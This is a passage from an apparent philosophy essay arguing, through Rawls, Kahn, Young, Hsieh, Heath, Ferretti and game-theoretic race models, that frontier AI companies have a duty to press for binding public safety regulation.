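Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, argues for a negative duty that does not depend on imposing anything. She accepts Johnson's argument and adds a second reason for herders to seek an agreement. The ruin of the pasture is an "essentially aggregative" harm, one that no contributing act would cause without the others. Kahn argues that no herder alone is responsible for it, and that the group is not responsible either, because the herders have no organisation and no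 shared goal. The thesis *Individuals, society and the world*, by contrast, defends a weak kind of collective responsibility for the predictable result of many people's acts, and derives from it a collective duty to set up a global institution to tackle climate change.

Kahn avoids the problem by appealing to precautions. People who put on a firework display must take steps beforehand to make injuries unlikely, even though they do not intend to hurt anyone. Similarly, herders must take reasonable precautions against contributing to the ruin of the pasture. They cannot reasonably be asked to give up grazing, their only income, but they can try to set up an agreement. An agreement is more likely to work than individual restraint because it needs only a critical mass of supporters, while individual restraint needs nearly everyone. Because the herders contribute to the danger, others can demand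 more of them than of bystanders. How much more depends on how serious and likely the harm is, how burdensome the effort would be, and how likely it is to succeed.

Some herders might reply that their efforts would make no difference. Kahn grants that this has force when many users are uncooperative, but not when few are, since one user's support can then matter a great deal. Even when many are uncooperative, she points to Shelly Kagan's argument that a small chance of changing the outcome can be as good a reason to act as the certainty of a tiny improvement. A developer's testimony will probably not decide whether a bill passes, but if it has a one in fifty chance of doing so, and the law would prevent a disaster, the developer has a substantial reason to testify.

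Kahn's account fits frontier developers well, and it may require more of them than of the herders. Kahn allows the herders to keep grazing because they could not otherwise feed their families. An AI company that slowed down might lose its lead and a lot of money, but its engineers could still feed theirs. The company would therefore need some other justification for continuing at full speed while it campaigned for regulation.

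An AI company's most likely justification for joining the race is that its presence makes the race safer, since a careful company at the frontier can set standards that a reckless one would not. If that is true, the company is not contributing to the harm and Kahn's duty does not apply to it, though Johnson's still does. The claim is hard to verify, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it.

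### Young, Buddeberg and shared responsibility

Young, an American political philosopher, developed a model of responsibility that does not depend on finding a culprit. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the version in Young's 2006 article, which took sweatshops as its main example. Ordinary liability works badly there because a shopper can say she did not know about the conditions, a manager that he was following instructions, and a factory owner that competitors would ruin him if he raised wages. Governments can set minimum standards, but incompetent or corrupt officials may fail to enforce them, and poor countries may fear losing the work.

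Young added a social connection model to the liability model, without seeking to replace it. On her model, everyone whose actions help to produce or maintain a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing it. This includes shoppers, producers, states and even the exploited workers, who know the conditions best and have the most reason to want change. The responsibility concerns what people should do together in the future, without blaming them for the past. How much responsibility a person has depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability, which Young defined as the ability to act through existing groups.

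A frontier developer has a great deal of power over the race, and it is privileged in that the race has brought it money and talent. Frontier developers have considerable collective ability because there are few of them, although Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A developer's interest is mixed, because rules would protect it from reckless rivals but also restrict its own growth. On the whole, these factors suggest that it has a large share of responsibility. Under Young's model, it cannot justify doing nothing by saying "If we slow down, someone else will take our place," which is the factory owner's excuse.

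Buddeberg combines Young's model with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that all people, as members of a community that communicates, share responsibility for discovering problems, getting them discussed and making sure that someone has the task of solving them. She compares Young's sweatshop workers to the workers who label training data in East Africa and South-East Asia, many of them on very short contracts and paid at or below subsistence level. She also extends shared responsibility to physical dangers, and notes a parallel between military AI and the nuclear arms race. In both, one side's possible use of the technology seems to force everyone else to develop it too. Her proposals include changing the law to slow AI development, so that people do not lose control of it.

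She thinks that even after a comprehensive AI law passes, as it has in the European Union, the public still has to examine how the law works and whether the ideas behind it are sound. In her view, the duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, whereas Kahn considers that chance when deciding how much effort to demand.

Buddeberg's view gives developers a less flattering role than the others do. She writes that some technology companies' calls for regulation seem at least partly "driven more by profit than by moral concerns", and that only a broad public debate can keep decisions out of the hands of lobby groups and the market. On her view, a developer could probably do its share by disclosing what it knows about the dangers and answering questions from the people its models affect. Drafting legislation would fit her view less well.

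The weakness of shared responsibility is that it is hard to tell when anyone has failed to meet it. If data labellers in Nairobi, people who use chatbots and the companies that build them are all responsible, Young's four factors show that the companies should do more than the others, but not what or how much. The model suits harms that millions of people cause without noticing. Blame may be appropriate when a handful of companies cause harm knowingly, and a developer could welcome a theory that does not blame it.

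| View | What triggers the duty | Who has it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Just institutions are missing | Everyone | Holds at least when the cost is not too great |
| Kant | People cannot avoid affecting one another and have no common law | Individuals and states | No cost limit; others may compel those who refuse |
| Johnson | Combined use threatens a shared resource that no one can save alone | Everyone, but mainly the users | Imperfect duty with no fixed amount of effort |
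| Pogge | Helping to impose an order that foreseeably and avoidably harms people | Those who help to impose it | Strict, unless they make reasonable efforts at protection and reform |
| Kahn | Contributing to a harm that only many acts together can cause | Contributors, more than bystanders | Reasonable precautions, given the danger, the cost and the chance of success |
| Young | Taking part in processes that produce structural injustice | Everyone involved, including victims | Varies with power, privilege, interest and collective ability; no blame |

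## Whether a company can hold such a duty

Rawls assigned the duty to individuals. Johnson and Young make demands of firms as well, but a sceptic can reply that a firm cannot have duties. On this view, "OpenAI opposed the bill" is shorthand for what some people at OpenAI did, and only those people can have done wrong.

### What a company needs to be a moral agent

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can act intentionally. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, a chart of offices with rules for when a decision counts as the company's. If an engineer at an AI company writes to her senator to complain about a safety bill, she is acting for herself. But if the policy team drafts the letter, the lawyers clear it and the chief executive signs it under a policy the board approved, the company has opposed the bill. The company's reasons may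 differ from those of everyone who handled the letter.

Being responsible takes more than acting for reasons, which a fox also does. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose recent work on group agency is influential, set three conditions for responsibility. The agent must face a choice between morally better and worse options, have the understanding and evidence to judge between them, and have enough control to act on that judgement. Frontier developers easily meet the first two, since they employ people to study how their models could hurt someone. Whether they meet the third depends on whether a bad test result can delay a release.

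It would be odd if a company could escape its duties by keeping moral objections from reaching the people in charge. Pettit proposes holding such a group responsible a little before it is ready, as parents do with teenagers, so that it will become ready.

List and Pettit's best-known argument shows why a company's judgement can't always be just the sum of its members' judgements, as the sceptic may still say it is. Three directors might agree, for example, that their company should release a model only if it has passed good enough tests and the company can monitor it well enough afterwards.

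| | Are the tests good enough? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and follows the answers, it releases a model that two of its three members want to hold back. If it votes directly on the release, it holds the model back while officially believing that both conditions for release are met. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. For similar reasons, List and Pettit think that a group can be at fault even when none of its members is.

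Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency. Two concern the group's purposes and its members' willingness to go along, two concern the voice that speaks for the group, and the fifth is a capacity for commitment. A developer claims that capacity when it publishes a safety policy in its own name and expects regulators and customers to rely on it, so it can hardly deny that it can be bound.

All this makes a company an agent, but not one of Rawls's "equal moral persons". People behind the veil of ignorance don't need to consider that they might turn out to be a company. A company can owe duties even if it has no interests that anyone must protect for their own sake.

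### Rawls's step from persons to nations

Rawls extended the natural duties beyond individuals. In *A Theory of Justice* he imagined a second meeting behind a veil of ignorance, between representatives of different nations. *The Law of Peoples*, a commentary that shares its title with Rawls's 1999 book, reads this as extending the natural duties to nations, so that they owe one another justice, mutual respect and mutual aid. In his 1999 book Rawls wrote of "peoples" instead of nations and included a duty to assist burdened societies.

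Rawls thought that nations, as well as individual people, could hold such a duty. A nation acts through its government, and a company acts through its board in much the same way. The comparison is weaker when it comes to aims. Rawls defined the national interest of a just state by the principles of justice, so its representatives care above all about keeping its institutions just. A company's directors start with products and returns, and usually treat justice as a limit on how they pursue them.

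Two writers have tried to extend Rawls's international theory to companies. The business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh (2004), in *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations*, argued that companies from rich countries can, under some conditions, have a limited duty to assist people in the developing economies where they operate, although this duty normally falls on governments. Tseung (2014), in *Corporations and Rawlsian Justice*, found that a fairly strict reading of Rawls would not make companies primarily responsible for assistance. She instead treats the duty as part of the transition from unjust to just conditions. Rawls's ideal theory does not settle who must carry out that transition, which leaves room for the political theorist David Miller's tests of who should fix a problem. These include who caused it, who has benefited from it and who is able to fix it. Frontier developers would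 have trouble avoiding responsibility under any of these tests.

Tseung also observes that a company exists only because the law supplies particular rules about property and organisation. She thinks Rawlsians should therefore ask whether justice permits the corporate form before they ask what corporations ought to do. Because a developer owes its existence to public rules, it cannot easily claim that making them is not its concern.

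### Hsieh and Wettstein on just institutions abroad

In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, Hsieh (2009) went further than in his earlier article. He argued that multinational companies must promote well-ordered social and political institutions in host countries that lack them, and he derived this from the duty not to cause harm, much as Pogge did for citizens of rich countries. A mining company in a country with no environmental regulator and no working courts shows the argument's appeal. Obeying the local law will not keep the company from poisoning a river, and the people downstream have nowhere to complain. If the company is serious about not harming them, it has a reason to help create a regulator and a court.

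Hsieh also rejects the objection that a foreign company which does this interferes in another country's affairs. The duty not to harm supports his reply, because the mine already affects people's lives, and if the company kept out of politics, they would have no say in how it does so. But in a later address, *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society*, Hsieh (2017) warned against making companies responsible for protecting people's rights against third parties. Doing so takes authority that normally belongs to states, and people have no formal means of holding a company to account for how it uses that authority. He would rather have companies strengthen public institutions than take over their role.

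The Swiss business ethicist Florian Wettstein (2010), in *For Better or For Worse*, accepted Hsieh's conclusion but argued that a duty not to harm could not support it alone, because a duty to further just institutions is a positive duty (a duty to do something) and so needs a positive ground. He found one in Stephen Kobrin's notion of "private political authority", the idea that some companies now hold the kind of power associated with governments. Wettstein argued that political authority brings political responsibility, which includes more than doing no harm.

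Neither version fits an American developer at home without some changes. Hsieh's conclusion is about countries whose institutions are missing or badly deficient, and the United States lacks only a particular law. His reason applies more widely, though, because a gap in the law can let a company endanger people in a well-governed country too. Risk is the harder problem, as it is for Pogge's argument. Hsieh admits in the 2017 address that his account still needs a theory of permissible risk, since almost everything anyone does would be forbidden if people had a claim against every risk of harm.

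Wettstein's complaint also has some merit. People can always meet a duty not to harm by stopping the harmful activity, so a developer could meet the duty Hsieh describes by never training the dangerous model. Hsieh's argument therefore gives developers a choice between helping to bring about rules and not building such models. For a company determined to build them, this has nearly the same force as a plain duty to seek rules.

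A company cannot escape Wettstein's duty in that way, but the duty comes from the company having political authority. In a democracy, voters are supposed to hold that authority through the people they elect, so it is worrying if a company has acquired some. If it has, the best case for a political duty is that the company should help a legislature take the authority back. That would be a reason for the company to work for binding public rules, but a poor reason for it to write them. On balance, Hsieh's version fits better at home, and a developer can accept it without thinking of itself as a kind of government.

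### Heath's rules for competitors

Hsieh and Wettstein were concerned with multinationals, while the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath asks what a company may do in ordinary competition, including at home. His answer, the market failures approach, starts from what justifies markets. Under the right conditions, competition leads to Pareto efficient outcomes, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

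This justification explains why businesses may treat each other in ways that would be rude elsewhere. Petrol stations would all earn more if they all kept their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the rest, so prices fall and drivers benefit. Society is better off if the stations don't cooperate to keep prices high. According to a review of Heath's 2014 essay collection, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath does not want a station owner about to lower her prices to wonder how she would like it if the station across the street did the same.

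The permission lasts only while competition keeps markets efficient. Rauterberg (2016) explains in *The Corporation's Place in Society* that when a market fails, a company can enrich its shareholders without making the economy more efficient, and that Heath forbids managers to do this. They must, for instance, keep down the costs they impose on outsiders and not exploit customers' ignorance. Heath compares these requirements to good sportsmanship, which demands more than following the letter of a game's rules.

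Under this approach, much of the racing between AI companies is wrong. If a company shortens its safety tests to beat a rival to market and the extra danger falls on the public, it is profiting from a cost it has pushed onto outsiders, even though no law requires the tests. Von Kriegstein, in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, sums up the approach, very roughly, as a duty on managers to act as if they were already complying with ideal regulation. This duty is more demanding than Johnson's view, which allowed herders to go on grazing until they had an agreement. Heath's 2023 book, *Ethics for Capitalists*, is slightly less demanding. According to Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, Heath's book holds that companies should refrain from imposing costs on others or at least minimise them.

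Heath mostly says what firms should not do about regulation. His 2014 book includes a rule against opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections, but no rule to seek such regulation where it is missing. His 2023 book leaves the relationship between firms and the state outside its scope. By Heath's list, a developer would break the rules by funding a campaign against a sound safety bill, but not by staying silent about the bill.

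Others have extended Heath's approach to politics. It permits companies to compete hard in the market, but not in making the market's rules. The ethicist Daniel Finn imagines northern American universities pressing for a rule that every college ice hockey team must practise outdoors on natural ice, which would favour those with the coldest winters. The universities may try to win under the existing rules but may not rig new ones. People who extend the approach this way infer that companies must not lobby to keep market failures in place. Some also infer that companies must help regulators correct the failures in their own industry, at least by supplying information, because nobody could write good rules without it.

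Hsieh quotes the philosopher Wayne Norman, who suggests that companies may have a duty to engage constructively with regulators over the harms in question, or at the very least "the duty not to engage destructively" with reasonable attempts to regulate. The weaker duty follows almost directly from Heath's approach. The stronger one is plausible for frontier developers, who know more about their models than any legislator does, but it also assumes that lawmakers cannot manage without their help. Even then, it only requires a developer to answer questions and share evidence when a bill is under way. A duty to campaign for a bill that nobody has yet introduced would need a different basis, such as Rawls's or Kahn's.

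Heath's standard of efficiency is also a problem. Hsieh points out that a ban on a harmful product usually leaves its sellers worse off, so neither the world with the ban nor the world without it is better by Pareto's test. A law that slowed frontier AI might leave some investors poorer, and then neither having the law nor going without it would be better by that test. The law would clearly pass only if every developer also preferred that all of them slow down, which is how some developers describe their situation. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach does not rule out significant harms even when markets work perfectly. That is a serious gap for AI safety, and a duty not to harm covers it better.

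Abraham Singer wants to add a duty to Heath's list: managers must help to reduce political, social and economic inequalities, as Blunden (2022) describes in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*. That would give a wealthy developer another reason to support good laws, but also a reason to be uneasy about how much its support counts.

### Loyalty to shareholders

A chief executive may accept all this in private and still say that she works for the shareholders. In the classic statement of this position, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a manager who spends company money on social goals in effect taxes the owners and decides how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials. This objection applies least to lobbying for a law. The campaign costs the company something, but the legislature decides whether to impose the much larger cost of compliance, as Friedman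 thought it should. Friedman also said that executives must conform to the basic rules of society, including "those embodied in ethical custom", which allows more room for social duties than his admirers usually admit.

American law gives directors more freedom than Friedman would. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts presume that directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest are serving the company. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule. A board that backs a licensing law can argue that an accident at a careless rival would damage the whole industry, or that customers will trust a regulated product more, and a court would almost certainly let the decision stand.

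Directors get into legal trouble when they disclaim any benefit to stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders had adopted against eBay, a minority stockholder, partly to protect the site's public-service culture. He held that the directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly sought not to maximise the company's value for stockholders. A board that said it was supporting a bill in order to shrink the company for humanity's sake would be taking a legal risk, though few boards would put it that way.

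A public benefit corporation has more freedom. Under Delaware law, it is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit, stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI turned its for-profit business into one in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up the status in 2024, so the form does not guarantee a lasting commitment.

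For the directors of such a company, loyalty to shareholders is a weak excuse for staying out of the debate over regulation. The law requires them to consider the people at risk, but gives those people little power to enforce this. In Delaware only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, so the nurse in Ohio cannot. Those who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead, she also required its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' returns, on matters of safety and security. It is not obvious whether the company's position on an AI bill is such a matter.

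Whatever the law allows, whether a manager's loyalty can cancel the company's duty is a separate moral question. Heath's 2023 book, as Mejia and Mass present it, gives a good answer. When an owner delegates a task, actions that were permissible for the owner become obligatory for the manager. But owners can't delegate permissions they never had, so if shareholders themselves are not permitted to profit from exposing the public to danger, they can't make it their manager's duty to do so for them.

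Von Kriegstein objects to another part of Heath's account. Heath's followers say that managers have a professional duty to protect the competitive market because the market defines their role, but von Kriegstein thinks the firm defines it. If he is right, a manager's role does not give her a duty to the public. Hsieh avoids this difficulty by holding that managers owe ordinary moral duties as human beings, whatever the purpose of their job.

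### Who has to act

A company can fulfill a duty only if particular people carry it out. The board has to settle the company's position on regulation, and it should know which trade associations and political groups the company funds. Otherwise the company may call for rules in its own name while funding groups that work to defeat them. The chief executive has to show that the company is serious about its position, for instance by testifying in person or by telling investors that the company wants rules that would slow it down.

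Policy staff do most of a company's lobbying but seldom choose its position. They can make sure what they tell lawmakers is accurate, and pass on what the company's safety researchers have found. If their employer tells them to weaken a bill that it praises in public, they should object, and they may have to refuse. The philosopher David Copp argues that a group can have a decisive duty while each member has only a partial reason to do her share, and that her other responsibilities may outweigh that reason. A junior analyst whose visa depends on her job could be in that position. Her situation would not excuse the company or the executive who gave the order.

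People who doubt that companies can have duties can follow Hsieh and assign the duty entirely to managers. Rawls's duty then applies to Amodei and Altman as individuals. This changes what the duty demands, because Rawls limits it by how much its holder must sacrifice. A strict law might cost a company's shareholders billions and still leave its chief executive very rich, so a sacrifice too great for the company may not be too great for her. A chief executive who resigns would also keep a personal duty, while her successor would take over responsibility for the company's duty.

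## Why a race between developers calls for public rules

Rawls's duty requires whoever holds it to further just institutions, so it applies to the AI race only if leaving the race without rules is unjust. A situation can be dangerous or wasteful without being unjust. For example, a mountain road with no speed limit is dangerous for everyone who drives on it, but it becomes unjust if haulage firms make money by speeding and their lorries hit villagers who had no say in the matter.

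### Safety, efficiency or justice

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Rawls's theory of justice already covers AI. Gabriel, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the basic structure of society as a set of "sociotechnical systems", meaning institutions whose behaviour depends on both people and technology. Algorithms help courts decide who gets parole, welfare offices decide who gets housing, and banks decide who gets a loan. Once these tools shape how major institutions distribute benefits and burdens, Gabriel thinks the principles for those institutions apply to the tools too.

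He takes two tests from Rawls. The first is whether a practice is necessary for background justice, the conditions that keep people's agreements free over time. Many separate bargains can leave some people so badly off that they must accept whatever the rich offer, and a just society has to correct for this. AI systems that decide who qualifies for welfare now carry out part of that correction. The second test is whether a practice has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life.

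A model that escaped its developer's control would have a profound impact. The model's connection to background justice is looser, since a company training a model isn't deciding anyone's benefits, and Gabriel calls attempts to extend the principles to a wider set of AI systems "somewhat inconclusive". He argues more firmly that AI outside the basic structure must still be compatible with just institutions, and that groups creating new technologies have "duties of deployment" to support those institutions and not subvert them. But these duties concern existing institutions, and the argument about the race needs a duty to build new ones.

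Another objection is that Rawls's principles are about rights and shares, not risks. A country could satisfy both principles and still let its AI companies take a one in a hundred risk of a disaster that would hit everyone equally. Nobody would have lost a liberty, and the danger would not make anyone's share smaller than anyone else's. A critic could call the policy reckless, or inefficient if the expected damage exceeds the gains, and still deny that it is unjust.

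Someone might answer that Rawls's basic liberties include the integrity of the person, which a company threatens if its product might kill people. Rawls also thought that the list of liberties depends partly on a society's technology, and Gabriel suggests adding a right to privacy because of what AI can now do. On the same grounds, people could claim a right not to have a private company risk their lives. But a right against all risk would forbid driving, so this answer needs the theory of permissible risk that Hsieh admitted he lacked.

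A better answer depends on who profits from the risk and who decides to take it. In the example, the disaster would hit everyone equally, but most of the profits would go to a few companies and their shareholders. The country has divided the benefits and burdens of AI very unequally, and Rawls's theory is about how institutions divide such things. Private companies also decide whether to take the risk. Gabriel follows the political theorist Langdon Winner in holding that citizens have a right to influence decisions about a technology if its impact is great enough. Without that right, he argues, they give up too much control over the future to private actors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are free and equal. This objection would hold even if the risk were worth taking on average.

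On the most plausible extension of Rawls, the race between developers is a matter of justice, because a few companies decide what dangers everyone else must live with and keep most of the gains. If the race were merely inefficient, a rule would be worth having only when its total benefits exceeded its costs, and very large profits could justify a good deal of danger. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues instead that justice must limit the pursuit of utility where fundamental rights are at issue. Those who think that risk lies outside Rawls's theory can still derive a duty from Kahn's precautions or Hsieh's duty not to harm.

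### Two invented races

An invented example shows why companies may be unable to stop racing on their own. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose once between being careful and going fast. The company figures are profits in arbitrary units. The public loses 5 for each company that goes fast.

| | Birch is careful | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | Alder 6, Birch 6, public 0 | Alder 2, Birch 8, public −5 |
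| **Alder goes fast** | Alder 8, Birch 2, public −5 | Alder 4, Birch 4, public −10 |

If Birch is careful, Alder makes 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If Birch goes fast, Alder makes 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. Alder therefore makes 2 more by going fast whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so both go fast and make 4 each, when they could have made 6 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

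Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any company that goes fast. Going fast is then worth 5 against a careful rival, less than the 6 from being careful, and 1 against a fast rival, less than the 2 from being careful. Any fine above 2 has this effect, provided the companies are sure they would have to pay it. Both companies then choose to be careful, so neither pays the fine, and each makes 2 more than it did without the law.

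Everyone in this race should want the rule, so Alder could lobby for it on purely selfish grounds. The companies might prefer a private agreement, but the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Even with an agreement, each company would still gain 2 by cheating. As Kant saw, people have little reason to hold back until something guarantees that others will do the same.

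Suppose instead that racing is profitable, because customers pay for faster progress and the damage falls on other people. Each company now makes 7 when both go fast, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Birch is careful | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | Alder 6, Birch 6, public 0 | Alder 2, Birch 8, public −5 |
| **Alder goes fast** | Alder 8, Birch 2, public −5 | Alder 7, Birch 7, public −10 |

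A company still gains 2 more by going fast if its rival is careful, but it now gains 5 more if its rival is fast. The companies also do better when both race than when both hold back, a pattern game theorists call deadlock. Each company gains 1 from the race, and the public loses 10.

A fine of 3 is no longer enough. Alder would be careful if it expected Birch to be careful (making 6 instead of 5), but it would go fast if it expected Birch to go fast (making 4 instead of 2). Only a fine above 5 makes being careful the better choice whatever the other company does. A fine of 1 would achieve nothing, because both companies would go fast, pay the fine and still make 6 each.

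In a deadlock, each company makes 6 under a strong rule and 7 without it, so only the public wants the rule. Neither company would sign a private agreement, and Heath's standard of efficiency does not clearly favour the rule either, because the rule leaves both companies worse off. A company that wanted credit for supporting regulation at little risk to its business could campaign for the fine of 1. Seeking binding rules serves a company's own interests in a prisoner's dilemma but requires a sacrifice in a deadlock, so companies in a deadlock have the strongest motive to deny that they have a duty to seek such rules.

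### Which race the AI companies are in

Some economic models of the AI race describe a prisoner's dilemma. In one, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three labs compete for a commercial prize that the first to finish is most likely to win, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all three stand to gain. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common pace that maximises their total payoff takes 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

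Those numbers depend on an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common pace still cuts that chance to about 4 per cent. Gan counts only the labs' gains and losses, so in the model every lab would benefit from a rule that made all of them slow down. Counting the public's losses in a catastrophe would favour a stricter rule, though counting customers' gains from better AI might favour a looser one.

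A real industry might also want rules because people judge its members together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, much as people remember the Three Mile Island accident devastating nuclear power. It suggests that compulsory insurance might therefore raise AI companies' profits as well as protect the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) likewise finds a gap between what firms invest in safety and what would be best for their industry.

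But many harms do companies little damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a stranger, the victim suffers and the developer may never hear of it. The AI race could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for catastrophes, which would ruin the companies too, and a deadlock for everyday harms. In that case, a developer could sincerely campaign for rules against catastrophes while fighting rules against everyday harms.

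Alder and Birch choose only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Each firm can hold back because it expects the other to do the same. If the danger is intermediate, the firms might settle into either racing or restraint, and if it is low, only racing is stable.

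This is the best reason to doubt that the race needs public rules, but it has limits. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a level of danger that is low for them could be intolerable for everyone else. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide what their newest AI models can do until release, which supports at least a rule on disclosure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result by assuming that the winner takes nearly everything. Competitors then race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, and making the catastrophe worse does not deter them. Whether companies would hold back without public rules therefore depends a good deal on how much the company in second place can still earn.

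An experiment suggests that people's behaviour in a race depends more on their rival than on the risk they run. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved them one step forward, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had, and tended to choose it when they were behind. Participants risked only their own winnings, and the findings about rivals come from unplanned analyses. Still, the pattern supports rules that visibly bind every developer over warnings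 to each company about its own risks.

### Ferretti's argument for public rules

The closest published application of the institution-building duty to AI companies is the philosopher Thomas Ferretti's *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* (2021). Ferretti starts from the "division of moral labor", an idea from Rawls and Samuel Scheffler. On this view, governments have the job of making society just, while individuals and businesses mainly have to support just institutions and follow the rules. This leaves people free to live as they see fit without constantly working out what justice requires. In his summary for Justice Everywhere, *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, Ferretti assigns the job of making society just to governments for reasons of legitimacy, compliance and coordination.

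Governments are more legitimate than companies because they can settle controversial questions by democratic procedures, in public, and answer for the result. Ferretti's example is Facebook, whose AI filters every post for content such as terrorist propaganda and hate speech. When people disagree about what is harmful, a company that removes posts on that scale can undermine free speech. The AI race raises the even more contested question of how much danger the public should accept in return for faster progress. Researchers at a frontier developer may understand the risks better than any senator, but that does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should accept.

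Governments can also secure stable compliance because they can use coercion. Ferretti has in mind rules such as those on privacy, but stable compliance also matters for speed in the invented races. If Birch goes fast, Alder loses 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 in the deadlock by keeping its promise to be careful, so each company has a reason to break its promise as soon as it doubts the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

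Ferretti argues that governments can coordinate by gathering information centrally and preventing private efforts from working against each other. He mentions AI's effects on the distribution of wealth, but the argument also applies to a race between developers. Each developer knows about its own near misses but not its rivals'. If five developers each defined a careful test differently, they might all suspect one another of cheating.

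Ferretti thinks companies should obey the law where adequate law exists and otherwise first try to improve public institutions. This means helping governments that lack legitimacy become more legitimate, supporting the rapid adoption of binding laws that cover the whole industry, and giving lawmakers the information they need to keep the law up to date. He calls helping governments to build regulation "businesses' ethical priority, not self-regulation". He considers self-regulation second best, permissible only when the better strategy is not possible.

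That last condition is too strict when applied to safety. Taken literally, it would forbid a developer from testing its models more thoroughly than the law requires while it could lobby instead. Ferretti's worry about legitimacy makes sense when a company decides contested questions for other people, as Facebook does when it removes their posts. A developer that spends another month looking for dangerous faults does not take such a decision away from the public. His order of priorities is more convincing as advice about which problem only the law can solve than as a reason to delay precautions.

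Ferretti mentions objections from Liam Murphy and Onora O'Neill. Murphy thinks institutions and individuals answer to the same principles, so people should pursue justice by whatever means work best. Gan's model gives this view some support. If one lab almost stops its capability research while its rivals continue, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about 27 per cent of the reduction the same restriction would achieve if it bound every lab. If the lab had to choose between slowing down and lobbying, lobbying would reduce the danger more only if it raised the chance of a rule binding every lab by more than 27 percentage points, which few companies could expect. But a lab can do both, and in Gan's model a voluntary pledge by all the labs to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

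Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Public bodies, companies and charities have adopted a great many non-binding ethical codes for AI, which seem not to have improved how AI organisations behave. Maclure and Morin-Martel don't dismiss AI ethics as window dressing, but they think it should focus on how organisations make decisions more than on teaching principles to individual engineers, and that this requires binding law. The law gives organisations a motive, as the fine does for Alder and Birch, and it also gives vague principles a definite meaning. Two developers might both sincerely promise to test their models thoroughly, one meaning a week and the other six months. Lawmakers or a regulator would have to decide what counts as thorough.

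The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent example of what Ferretti calls second best. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that it includes no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still has the same reason to race. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. On Ferretti's view, they should now press for that.

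### Foreign rivals, slow governments and bad standards

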